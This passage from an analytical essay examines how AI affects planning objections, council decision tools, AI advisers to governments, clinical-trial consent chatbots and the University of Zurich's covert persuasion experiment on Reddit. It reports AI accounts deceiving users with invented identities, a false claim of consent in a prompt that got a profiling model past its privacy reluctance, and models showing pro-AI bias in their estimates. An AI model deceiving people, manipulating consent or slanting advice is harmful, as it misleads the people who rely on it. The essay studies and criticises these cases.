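However, the known cases give little support to this view as a claim about persuasion. In Utah the pressure came from the White House, and Colorado was facing lawsuits. Existing legal rights, not a successful campaign, protect many of the data centres under construction. The industry also lost in places that received much less attention than an election, including the governor's office in Connecticut.

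Fear of voters may now limit quiet influence as well. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be more afraid of opposing voters on AI than of pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive group and would like this to be true, but candidates had reason to agree. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas, Ohio and other states who campaigned on unease about data centres and won.

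Local defeats can also outlast the campaigns that led to them. A measure passed by voters is often harder to undo than a council ordinance, which the council can repeal at its next meeting. National Law Review notes that a growing number of communities want a direct say in major projects. Where they get one, developers will need the agreement of voters as well as the council.

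## When objectors and officials use AI too

Residents who opposed data centres in 2026 could sometimes force a public vote, but most building projects never go to one. In England, a builder usually needs planning permission from the local council, and anyone can object in writing. Planning officers decide most applications, and committees of elected councillors decide many of the disputed ones. Residents used to need a consultant for a professional objection, which could cost thousands of pounds, but by late 2025 AI services were selling objections for less than £100.

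AI makes it easier to oppose a project as well as to seek approval for one. An applicant who uses AI to get a permit sooner may face neighbours who use similar tools to object, and a council that uses AI to sort submissions from both sides.

### Objections for £45

One such service, Objector AI, analyses a planning application and ranks possible objections by impact, according to *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons. If it finds valid grounds, the resident can pay £45 for letters, reports, a video and speeches. *Planning*, a page by the local civic group Guildford Society, lists a £249 version for larger schemes and says neighbours can split the cost. A rival, PlanningObjection.com, charges £99 for a letter, according to *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*, in the property trade magazine The Negotiator.

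Hannah George, a co-founder of Objector AI, says the service "levels the playing field" for residents who cannot afford a consultant. She has a point, since developers have long hired lawyers and planning specialists. She also says the company checks each application for free and tells residents whether they have valid grounds, which should discourage hopeless objections. The company says it reduces errors by comparing the results of two AI systems. Pinsent Masons and the Guildford Society report no independent test of these claims.

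Other residents use ordinary chatbots. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, which criticizes AI-written objections, describes a resident who accidentally sent the council an entire conversation with ChatGPT. The resident had asked for a letter about a plan for 160 homes, then asked if there was anything to add. ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the combined effect of other developments, none of which the resident seemed to have worried about before.

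Councils consult neighbours partly to learn what they know about the area. When a chatbot adds points that could apply to almost any site, such as flood risk, an officer will find it harder to tell what the resident has noticed. But the officer can't ignore a point about flooding just because it came from a chatbot, since the site may really be at risk.

### How much AI adds to the pile

Evidence about the volume of AI-written objections comes from individual cases and from people who work in local government or planning. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester in 2025, but gives no source for the number. Longwall describes a resident who sent more than 500 emails, all apparently written by AI, about a housing application in the Midlands. The emails included an error-filled 160-page report on the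 applicant's 35-page transport statement.

Councils are receiving more AI-generated comments, according to *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* from the Planning Advisory Service, which supports English councils. Some are too long and cite policies or court cases that do not exist. Council lawyers see the same pattern in complaints generally. In Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), Deborah Evans, who heads their association, says a typical complaint has grown from about two pages to about 20. Councils get no extra money for reading them.

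The clearest account of AI delaying an approval comes from Estonia, where the municipality of Põhja-Pärnumaa began to receive very long submissions while it was planning wind farms. Its head, Madis Koit, told ERR News that planning could not continue until officials had responded to people's opinions, which included hundreds of AI-generated questions (*Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions*). He did not explain how he knew that AI had written the questions. Questions written by people would have caused much the same delay, but few people would have had time to write so many.

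More objections do not necessarily lead to more refusals. English planning officers, like US agencies, judge comments by their substance, not their number. Haycock (2026), in *AI In Planning Casework*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, says 100 poor arguments are unlikely to get much weight, while one good point can affect the decision. PlanningObjection.com tells its customers that the case for refusal gets stronger the more objections a council receives, according to *War of the AI NIMBY bots (I am furious!)*, a hostile blog post that quotes the company. That claim is more plausible for a committee of councillors, who need votes, than for an officer.

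Officers still have to read and record every objection, so even a weak one takes time. An opponent may only need to cause delay, especially when the rest of a project is fast. An extra half-year of approval lengthens the ten-year project from the earlier example by 5%. Once AI has cut the project to 2.8 years, the same half-year lengthens it by 18%. Faster research therefore gives opponents more power to hold a project back, and gives the developer more reason to hurry the approver.

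### A simple model of the contest

Economists often describe contests such as lobbying with a formula in which each side's chance depends on its share of the total effort. Let a be the applicant's effective effort and b the objectors'. The chance of approval is then

a / (a + b)

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose supporters and opponents of a project each send a council 500 submissions, and an official needs two minutes to read each one. Suppose also that AI makes a side more effective by letting it send more.

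| Who uses AI | a | b | Chance of approval | Submissions | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 33 hours |
| Only the applicant | 10 | 1 | 91% | 5,500 | 183 hours |
| Only the objectors | 1 | 10 | 9% | 5,500 | 183 hours |
| Both, but the applicant's AI is better | 10 | 3 | 77% | 6,500 | 217 hours |
| Both equally | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10,000 | 333 hours |

An applicant gains a great deal if no one else uses AI. If both sides become ten times more effective, the odds are even again, but the official has ten times as much to read. An official working 37 hours a week would need nine weeks to read it all, instead of less than one. Equal access to AI can therefore slow approval without changing the result.

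Neither side can safely stop using AI on its own, because its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 9%. Both would be better off with a limit that applied to everyone, such as a maximum number of words, which would keep the odds even and save the official's time.

The model leaves out the merits of the project. A house that would block a fire exit should be refused however many people support it. The model also assumes that extra submissions have some influence. If officials follow the rule that repetition adds no weight, the extra 9,000 submissions only add reading time. AI would influence these officials more by finding one good argument that nobody had noticed.

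### Why the two sides may not be equal

A £45 objection brings residents' writing costs closer to a developer's, but the developer can also pay for evidence. A chatbot can tell residents that a traffic study looks weak, but it can't go out and count the cars. A developer can pay an engineer to do that, and a lawyer to question the residents' expert at an inquiry.

The quality of the models may matter too. AI has been more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations, which suggests that a side without AI would be at a disadvantage. The disadvantage of using a cheap model against an expensive one could be much smaller, but in the table the applicant still gains from that difference. An applicant can also give its model confidential surveys and records of earlier applications that residents have never seen.

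Unequal interests could be harder to correct. A housing developer may earn millions from a single permission, and the people next door may lose their view, so both have good reason to pay for AI. Most of the families who would live in the new homes don't know it yet, and they write nothing. Cheap AI could strengthen the developer and the nearest neighbours while leaving out many others with a stake in the decision.

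AI companies have influence too, because they decide what their chatbots will help with. PAS wrote its guidelines partly for chatbots. It asks them to keep comments on planning applications to 800 to 1,000 words, to say when they can't confirm a policy, and not to encourage automated mass submissions. Companies that followed this advice would make councils' work easier. But an AI company could also make its chatbot less helpful to residents who want to object to the company's data centre. None of the British accounts suggests that a company has done this, and residents could switch to another model if they noticed.

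### What the rules ask of people who use AI

The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals and examines large infrastructure projects, allows AI but asks people to declare it. Under its *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, a person who used AI to write or substantially change a submission should say what the AI did, what checks they made, and that they take responsibility for accuracy. People don't need to declare spelling and grammar tools. Someone who misuses AI may have to pay other people's costs.

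When the Inspectorate first issued these rules in September 2024, it asked for the name of the AI tool, its sources, the date of use and labels within the document. The September 2026 version omits all of these. Haycock notes that the guidance is not binding, and he still sees very long submissions with factual errors and no declaration. For nationally significant infrastructure projects, however, officials can reject a submission that does not declare its use of AI.

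The Inspectorate's guidance doesn't cover ordinary applications to councils, although residents send many of their AI-written objections there. Iain Gilbey of Pinsent Masons wants councils to accept only submissions whose authors say whether they used AI. Some councils, including North Norfolk, already ask this of applicants. North Norfolk warns that "AI-driven bulking" can make it harder for officials to reach a decision, according to Forecourt Trader's *Council warns artificial intelligence can hinder planning applications*. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, describes growing use of AI in first drafts of planning statements, heritage assessments and financial viability studies.

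A declaration makes someone responsible for the claims in a submission but doesn't limit its length. Evans told Peters that many councils are considering word limits, or asking residents to explain their concerns aloud. A word limit would rule out the 160-page report but not the 500 emails. To prevent those, a council would need a limit on emails per person and the kinds of identity checks that agencies have considered for public comments.

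The national government has been more cautious. The housing ministry told Peters that AI makes it easier for people to deal with their council, "which is a good thing". It recognised that councils could receive more enquiries and said it would monitor the problem, but its statement contained no plan to restrict AI-written objections.

### Councils and agencies that use AI

Councils have begun to use AI to read what people send them. English councils must consult the public several times while preparing a local plan, which sets out where building can happen, and the government expects them to finish each plan in 30 months. The Royal Town Planning Institute's *Are we consulting with people* predicts that AI will increase the number of responses.

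In a trial of PlanAI, a tool developed by Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool, the time to analyse consultation responses fell from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. These figures come from *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), by the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), which funded the work. Five other planning authorities then tried the tool, and the average time saving across the pilot was around 90%.

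The saving applies to only one step. Some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool until the results were usable. Greenwich found that the software had linked some comments to the wrong policies. Some reports on themes also did not at first show which issues had drawn many responses and which few, so officers still had to check the results.

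Greater Cambridge also let people refuse AI analysis, and about 5% did. Officers read those responses themselves. If these take as long to read as the average response, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up of the whole task to 20 times, however fast the software becomes. The council thought the manual reading was worth doing to avoid discouraging people from taking part.

Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils are testing another tool, a prototype that would help officers decide householder applications, such as those for loft conversions. It sorts the applications, summarises the main information and gives the officer an initial assessment. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) presents it as a way to process applications faster. According to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system*, the aim is to cut the average time from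 eight weeks to four, and an officer must approve every assessment. Householder applications make up nearly 70% of the total, so success would give officers much more time for disputed projects.

Four weeks is a target, not a result from the trials. Loft conversions are also routine, and a tool that speeds them up may do little for a power station with 10,000 objections. The government developed the prototype with Google DeepMind and other companies. Google needs permission to build data centres, so it would have a conflict of interest if councils later used such a tool to assess its applications.

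In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses AI to judge whether each public comment supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their tone. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, reports former officials' warning that courts could overturn rules made with such tools. Federal law requires agencies to give reasons for their rules, and people generally can't see how an AI system reached its conclusion.

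The risk depends on what the agency uses AI for. If AI sorts the comments and staff read them and write the reasons for the decision, a judge can review those reasons in the usual way. An agency that relied on the AI's summary alone would find it harder to show that it had considered an important objection. Sorting comments by support and opposition could also hide the only correction to the agency's cost estimate in a folder marked "opposed".

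In Britain, the Planning Inspectorate tells councils to send the original comments and not only AI summaries, because a summary could omit a point the inspector must consider and might not comply with the regulations. If a resident uses a chatbot to expand two concerns into ten pages and the council uses software to reduce those pages to a paragraph, an important concern could be lost at either step.

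Automation can also help officials discard false material. In a 2023 British consultation on vaping, officials identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots and removed them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*.

### Shulman's case for honest AI advisers

All these tools help officials handle existing procedures. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that trustworthy AI advisers could go further by showing governments which procedures cause harmful delay and persuading leaders to change them.

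Shulman's main example is COVID-19. Vaccine developers could have tested their products sooner through challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. He thinks an AI adviser could have told a president how many months these trials would save and what would delay them, such as disputes over producing a suitable virus or committees that took the weekend off instead of deciding three days earlier. The adviser could also have identified which regulation to cancel or which official to replace.

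Shulman thinks AI advice could change what officials do because they often delay to avoid blame. An official who approves a harmful vaccine may lose her job, while few people will blame her for deaths during a delay. If everyone could see that a trusted AI had recommended approval, she could cite the advice in her defence. Refusing would also become risky, because voters would know she had ignored the advice.

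On this view, a faster approval can also be better informed. The adviser tells the official what people lose because of the delay, which an applicant might exaggerate and a cautious agency might never calculate. It doesn't have to flatter her or hide anything from her. An honest adviser would also sometimes recommend a refusal or a longer trial, so an applicant couldn't count on its support.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that some social questions may be impossible to answer without experiments, that many people may not trust a good adviser, and that politicians may want power more than accurate information. Shulman replied that some people already forecast better than others, so improvement is possible. He said leaders could act on good advice without first convincing everyone, because they want results that voters will like. He also thought that even 5% of voters could have a large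 effect if they took honest AI advice seriously and switched sides because of it.

These replies work better for delays that nobody wants than for disagreements about values. Hardly anyone would defend a committee that took three days longer because of a weekend. In the eteplirsen case, however, FDA officials disagreed about how much evidence to require for a drug for dying children. An adviser could improve the estimate of the drug's effect, but someone would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

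Protection from blame may free careful officials to make sensible decisions, but it may also let careless ones approve whatever the AI recommends. So officials would need to remain answerable for how they used the advice, as the Planning Inspectorate's guidance requires of people who use AI in their submissions.

People may also trust an adviser without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Donation decisions did not differ between the groups. AI did increase donations in the earlier experiment with Save the Children, but it had instructions to persuade people to give. Neither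 experiment involved a leader deciding on policy, so Shulman's prediction remains untested.

### Whether AI advice favours AI

Shulman himself saw bias in AI advisers as a serious problem. An official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI might get advice that suits OpenAI, and she would have no easy way to tell. Shulman concluded that people would need ways to test an adviser before trusting it with important decisions.

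Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models for a related tendency. They first asked the models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest or what company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. That alone doesn't prove bias, because AI may have been a good recommendation and nobody knows how often it should appear.

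Their second experiment had a better standard of comparison. The models estimated salaries for 2,004 real jobs, half of them related to AI, and the researchers compared the estimates with government records. They matched each AI job with others in the same occupation, industry and state. The models overestimated pay by an average of 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

The researchers then changed only the job title. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in the matched pairs actually paid only 2.7% more. In a third experiment, the models overestimated the number of degrees and other credentials that AI courses awarded, by about 28% more than for similar computing courses. Both the salary and course estimates favoured AI in all 11 models.

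A similar error could lead a council to approve a project it should refuse, even if nobody had tried to persuade it. Suppose a data centre would bring a town £10 million a year in wages but cost residents £10.5 million a year. The council should refuse it. If a chatbot overestimated the wages by 10%, they would appear to be £11 million, and the project would seem worth approving. Such an error would matter most when the decision was close.

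The experiments measured a preference for AI as a field, not for the company that made the model, and included no requests for advice on regulation or permits, so they do not test Shulman's exact worry. The bias may also be unintended, since a model could learn to favor AI from its training text. The researchers switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could and gave the models no internet access, so an adviser that looked up actual salaries might do better.

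The results do weaken the safeguard of consulting more than one AI system. Shulman suggests that political rivals could each rely on systems their own side had built or checked, and a council might similarly ask several companies' models the same question. Comparing the answers would reveal a bias that only one model had. But if all the models lean the same way, as these 11 did, the council could take their agreement as evidence that they are right. Trabelsi and colleagues found the error by comparing the models' estimates with official records. A council could check wage estimates for existing data centres the same way, but it has no such records for how a new one will affect electricity bills ten years from now.

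## Consent from research participants: clinical-trial chatbots and the Reddit experiment

The law protects a person's decision to join a drug trial more strictly than a council's decision to approve a data centre, even though the council decides for a whole town and she decides only for herself. Researchers must tell a possible participant why she might want to refuse, and she can leave the study after agreeing to join. A developer can mostly choose which points to stress to a council.

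Researchers have a reason to hurry patients into deciding. Suppose a trial needs 300 people and its staff can approach 50 eligible patients a month. If 20% of those patients agree, recruitment takes 30 months. If a chatbot raises the share to 30%, recruitment takes 20 months. The researchers save ten months whether the chatbot explained the study better or wore people down.

### What researchers must do before someone joins a study

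*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) lists five conditions for consent to medical treatment: the patient must be capable of making the decision, receive the relevant information, understand it, act voluntarily and be able to communicate her choice.

In the United States, the main consent rule for federally supported research is section 46.116 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). Researchers may seek consent only in circumstances that give people enough opportunity to consider the decision and that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence". They must begin with a short presentation of the main reasons for and against taking part. They must also describe the foreseeable risks, the expected benefits and any alternative treatments, and tell people that they can refuse or withdraw without penalty.

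The section does not define coercion or undue influence. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of the principles behind the US rules, describes coercion as a threat of harm, and undue influence as an excessive or improper reward "or other overture". A chatbot could therefore break the rule without threatening anyone or offering money, depending on what counts as an improper overture. For example, it might break the rule by reminding a frightened patient every evening that places in the trial are running out.

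The FDA's *Informed Consent Information Sheet* counts recruitment, including advertising, as the start of the consent process. A company therefore could not avoid the consent rules by having a persuasive chatbot recruit participants and a nurse collect their signatures.

An ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board) can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, and the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare, among other conditions. Where appropriate, researchers must give participants more information afterwards.

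### A chatbot in place of a junior doctor

The best-known proposal for using AI to seek consent is about surgery, not research. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical patient, Jane, who wants tubal ligation, an operation that permanently prevents pregnancy. In the weeks before the operation, an app explains the procedure and answers her questions. Her doctor receives a transcript and confirms her consent on the day of surgery.

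The app would replace a conversation that often goes badly. Surgeons commonly leave it to junior doctors, and in a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In another survey, cited in the 2025 article by Allen and colleagues, 49% of 550 British surgeons finished consent discussions in ten minutes or less.

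Allen and colleagues also discuss what could go wrong. A language model can state false information fluently, and patients may click through its explanation as they click through terms of use. The model cannot bear responsibility for a mistake, so the surgeon has to review the transcript, which uses up some of the time saved. Some courts may not let surgeons delegate the explanation at all. In 2017 Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled that a neurosurgeon had not obtained valid consent because he had left part of the explanation to an assistant.

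They reply that most of these problems already exist with junior doctors, and that a transcript at least lets someone check what the patient heard. They conclude that wherever a surgeon may delegate consent to a junior doctor, a language model would probably do the job better.

This argument is harder to apply to research. Jane has already discussed her options with her doctor, and the operation is for her own benefit. A company running a trial needs participants whether or not the drug will help them. Allen and colleagues suggest that language models could enrol far more participants than human staff could, but they say this needs a separate ethical analysis.

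In the simulated conversation, Jane says she is unsure about the operation but does not want to upset her partner. The model tells her that the decision is hers and mentions less permanent alternatives. A model instructed to fill a trial could treat the same hesitation as an objection to overcome.

### What studies of AI and consent have measured

AI can speed up recruitment without changing anyone's mind. Allen and colleagues cite a study of Gia, a chatbot that sought consent to genomic research. People completed the consent process 11 days sooner after referral with Gia than with human staff, perhaps partly because they did not have to wait for an appointment.

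AI can also find more people to ask. US rules let an ethics board approve a search of medical records for eligible patients before those patients have consented to anything. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Ozan Unlu and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, compared manual screening of heart-failure patients' records with screening assisted by a language model. The 4,476 patients were split about equally between the two methods, and 35 joined a study after AI-assisted screening, compared with 19 after manual screening. The model did not talk to the patients, so the increase did not come from better explanation or pressure.

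There is some evidence that chatbots help people understand what they are agreeing to. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial on consent to coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. Patients who asked GPT-3 their questions understood the risks significantly better than those who went through the usual process with a doctor, and the two groups were about equally satisfied.

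The review also covers a simulated consultation about surgery, in which people talked to GPT-4 for 15 to 20 minutes. Afterwards, 86% found the information clear and 71% felt informed enough to decide, but only 57% felt respected and would recommend the process. These percentages match 6, 5 and 4 out of 7, so the group may have been very small.

Neither study asked people to join research. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a survey about cancer trials that comes closer to that decision. GPT-4 turned the trials' consent forms into plain summaries, and more than 80% of respondents reported better understanding and greater interest after reading them. The model made errors when it added explanations that were not in the original form.

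Respondents judged their own understanding, which is a weak measure because people in the persuasion experiments with debaters and canvassers felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The respondents' greater interest is even harder to interpret. A patient may become interested because she now understands what a trial offers, or because the summary makes the risks seem smaller than the form did.

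Patients may not notice such a problem themselves, because someone who has never heard of a risk can't tell that it is missing from a summary. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, another review, reports that GPT-4 made consent forms easier to read while keeping the necessary medical and legal content, but that specialists were generally more critical than people without medical training.

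Chatbots could also relieve existing pressure to take part in research. *RESPECT*, an article about a conversational system for research consent, suggests that such a system could help people swayed by deference to authority or a wish to seem a model participant. A patient may find it easier to ask software a basic question, or to refuse it, than to disappoint the doctor who treats her. If so, a good consent chatbot might lower enrolment, which would make the trial take longer.

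### How to tell better understanding from pressure

Common measures of a consent tool's quality don't distinguish explanation from persuasion. Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could write trial consent forms that were easier to read, understand and act on. A form could have all of these useful qualities and still steer people towards joining.

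A better test would randomly assign patients to learn about the same trial from the usual form and a conversation with staff, a chatbot told only to explain, or a chatbot told to recruit. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the chatbot's explanation, and comparing the two chatbot groups would show the added effect of the instruction to recruit.

| Measurement | Sign of better understanding | Sign of pressure |
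|---|---|---|
| Comprehension test before signing | Scores rise along with enrolment | Enrolment rises but scores do not |
| Enrolment by the recruiting chatbot | About the same as with the neutral explainer | Clearly higher than with the neutral explainer |
| Early withdrawals | No increase | More people leave soon after joining |
| Response to a less attractive trial | Fewer people join when they learn its drawbacks | Enrolment rises regardless |

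The comprehension test should cover the risks, the alternatives and the right to leave, because a patient could score well on questions about the study's purpose without knowing that she may refuse to take part. Researchers have already used GPT-4 to write multiple-choice questions from the consent forms for cancer trials (Waters, *AI meets informed consent*, 2025). People should still check the questions, particularly if the same company supplies the chatbot and the test.

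No single measurement would settle the question. A patient may understand every risk and still agree only because the chatbot made refusal seem selfish. Withdrawal rates are also ambiguous, because a well-informed participant may leave over side effects, while one who found it hard to refuse may find it just as hard to leave. The last row of the table is the most informative, because an honest explanation should sometimes lead people to decline.

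Withdrawals also limit how much time a trial can save by pressuring people to enroll. In the earlier example, a chatbot raised recruitment from 10 to 15 people a month. If one of those 10 and six of those 15 later left, nine would remain either way. The trial would finish no sooner, and the people who left would have taken on some of its risks for nothing.

None of the studies described above compared a neutral chatbot with a recruiting one. The angiography trial measured comprehension, but how well people understand the risks does not show why they agreed. An ethics board might reject a recruiting chatbot for a trial with serious risks. Researchers could begin with a harmless study, such as a sleep diary, though people may resist pressure more when a decision matters to their health.

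### AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView without getting their consent. The Reddit forum has almost four million members, who can post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes someone's view, that person can award its author a symbol called a delta.

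The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how software chose posts that a model could answer without recent news and randomly assigned each to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments. For the third kind, the team trained a model on comments that had earned deltas, to imitate the forum's style.

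The software generated 16 possible replies to each post, and an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment first to exclude harmful content.

| Type of comment | Share that received a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
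| AI in the forum's style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human replies | 3% | 2% to 3% |

On these figures, the AI comments were three to six times as successful as human ones. The personalised comments did only about one percentage point better than the generic ones, well within the margin of error, so the profiling that many users found most disturbing may have added nothing. The human figure includes anyone who replied directly to a post, however carelessly. But the draft also reports that the personalised comments had a higher average success rate than 98% of experienced members who had earned at least 30 deltas.

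### How much the results prove

The team excluded deleted posts, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. If people were more likely to delete a post when no reply had persuaded them, the published rates are too high. If the three groups were about equal in size and none of the excluded posts had led to a delta, the overall AI rate would be about 7%, still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a similar overall rate, though it counts comments rather than posts.

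A bigger problem is that many comments contained invented experiences. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released. The AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal history, in 42.9% of them and appealed to experience for authority in 64.7%.

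We therefore can't tell from the experiment how well honest AI arguments would have worked. A human who invented a suitable life story for every debate might also have earned more deltas. The released archive does not record which model or group produced each comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not compare how well comments with and without false identities did within each of the team's three groups.

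The setting also limits what the results show about approval. People on r/ChangeMyView have asked others to challenge them, and they give up nothing by awarding a delta, which can mark a small change of mind. Nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. According to the draft, no user suspected during the experiment that AI had written the comments. This is stronger evidence of how easily such a campaign could stay hidden than of how it would influence a vote or a permit.

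### Could the researchers have asked first?

The team argued that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the team also called the research low-risk and said its likely benefits substantially outweighed the risks. These arguments resemble the case for waiving consent under the American rules, which did not govern the Swiss team.

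The argument about practicality has some force, since people who know they may be talking to a machine can behave differently. But researchers can obtain consent without revealing everything about a study. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, two ethics bodies approved the experiments and all participants gave informed consent, even though the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. The Zurich team could have asked forum members to join a study of online debate and told them about the AI at the end.

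The claim of minimal risk is weaker. A survivor of sexual assault might confide in an account that falsely claims the same experience. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed that the study was low-risk and said the discussion on Reddit showed that it had caused harm. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research laboratory at Cornell University, worried about the forum itself, which depends on members trusting that they are talking to people.

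The forum also had rules against bots and undisclosed AI comments. Those rules were not a formal answer to a research proposal, but they gave the team good reason to expect that members would refuse. That likely refusal did not justify failing to ask. And because members did not know about the experiment, they could not exercise their right to withdraw from it.

According to press reports at the time, the profiling model's instructions said that users had given informed consent and that the model did not need to worry about privacy or ethics. The users had not consented. If a model is reluctant to profile people without their consent, a developer can overcome that reluctance with one false sentence, because the model has no way to check whether they agreed.

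### What the ethics committee did and did not prevent

The draft states that the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study. But by the university's account, reported in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a faculty committee reviewed the proposal in April 2024 as one of four studies and described the Reddit part as "exceptionally challenging". The committee recommended that the researchers inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules.

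The committee had identified the main problems seven months before the first comment appeared, but it could not make the team follow its advice. The university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The forum's moderators said that the team later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

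The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The team at first defended the study and later apologised. The faculty's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator but told the moderators that it had no power to block publication. It added that doing so would be disproportionate because the findings were important and the risks minimal.

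The researchers then decided "of their own accord" not to publish, according to a university statement in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Public anger and the threat of legal action probably influenced them more than the committee's advice, which they had already ignored.

A drug company could not skip consent as easily as the Reddit team did. It needs hospitals to give people the drug, and a regulator can inspect the consent records before accepting the results. The Reddit team needed only accounts and access to AI models, and no one outside the team had to approve each comment. An approval stage is much easier to avoid when the applicant doesn't need help from anyone who checks for approval.

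The university has said its committee will review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. But it also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. If that is right, the researcher could still have opened the accounts even after a stricter committee refused the proposal.

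## Whether approval obtained by AI persuasion is legitimate consent

The members of r/ChangeMyView never agreed to take part in the Zurich experiment, so they clearly did not consent. Cases in which the approver knew about the request and said yes are harder to judge. A signed permit or a majority vote records approval, but that approval is legitimate consent only if people gave it under conditions that make it morally or politically binding.

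Suppose a company needs a town council's permission for a data centre and uses an AI system to win it. The system could give the councillors a true and complete argument, including the likely rise in electricity bills. It could flood them with hundreds of true claims, chosen so that none counts against the project. Or it could write them letters from residents who do not exist. Most people would accept a permit won by the complete argument and reject one won by invented residents. They would disagree about a permit won by the one-sided claims, and the main theories of consent disagree about it too.

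### Consent as authorisation

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two senses of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally permits someone to carry out a proposal, while substantially understanding it and being substantially free of control by others. The second is effective consent, which is any consent that satisfies the rules of the relevant institution.

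Autonomous authorisation and effective consent do not always occur together. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* describes Carol, a hypothetical 19-year-old who donates a kidney to her injured twin after long discussions with doctors and friends. She authorises the operation autonomously, but her consent is not effective because her state sets the age of consent to surgery at 21. The reverse happens when a patient signs a consent form without reading it. The hospital has her signature, but she has not authorised the procedure because she does not know what it involves.

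A council's permit is effective consent if the vote followed the legal procedure. Whether the councillors also authorised the project depends on what they understood and what influenced them. Faden and Beauchamp's definition covers only patients and research participants, who decide about their own bodies, so it must be extended somewhat to apply to a councillor, who decides for a town. But their description of authorising applies well to her. A person who authorises something, unlike one who merely gives in, uses her own power to give another person the right to act and takes on some responsibility for the result.

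Faden and Beauchamp sort influences into persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Persuasion appeals to reasons that the listener can accept as her own, and it never controls her. Coercion uses a threat so severe that she cannot resist it, so it always controls her. Manipulation falls between the two and may control her a great deal or hardly at all. A company that needs a permit can manipulate town councillors' options, for example by offering the town a sports hall in return. It can also manipulate information by misleading the councillors about what they are choosing, or manipulate them psychologically by playing on their guilt or fear.

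On this account, the complete argument counts as persuasion, and councillors who accept it authorise the data centre. The invented letters are manipulation of information. If the letters changed the outcome of the vote, the councillors acted on a false belief about what the town wanted, and their authorisation is defective.

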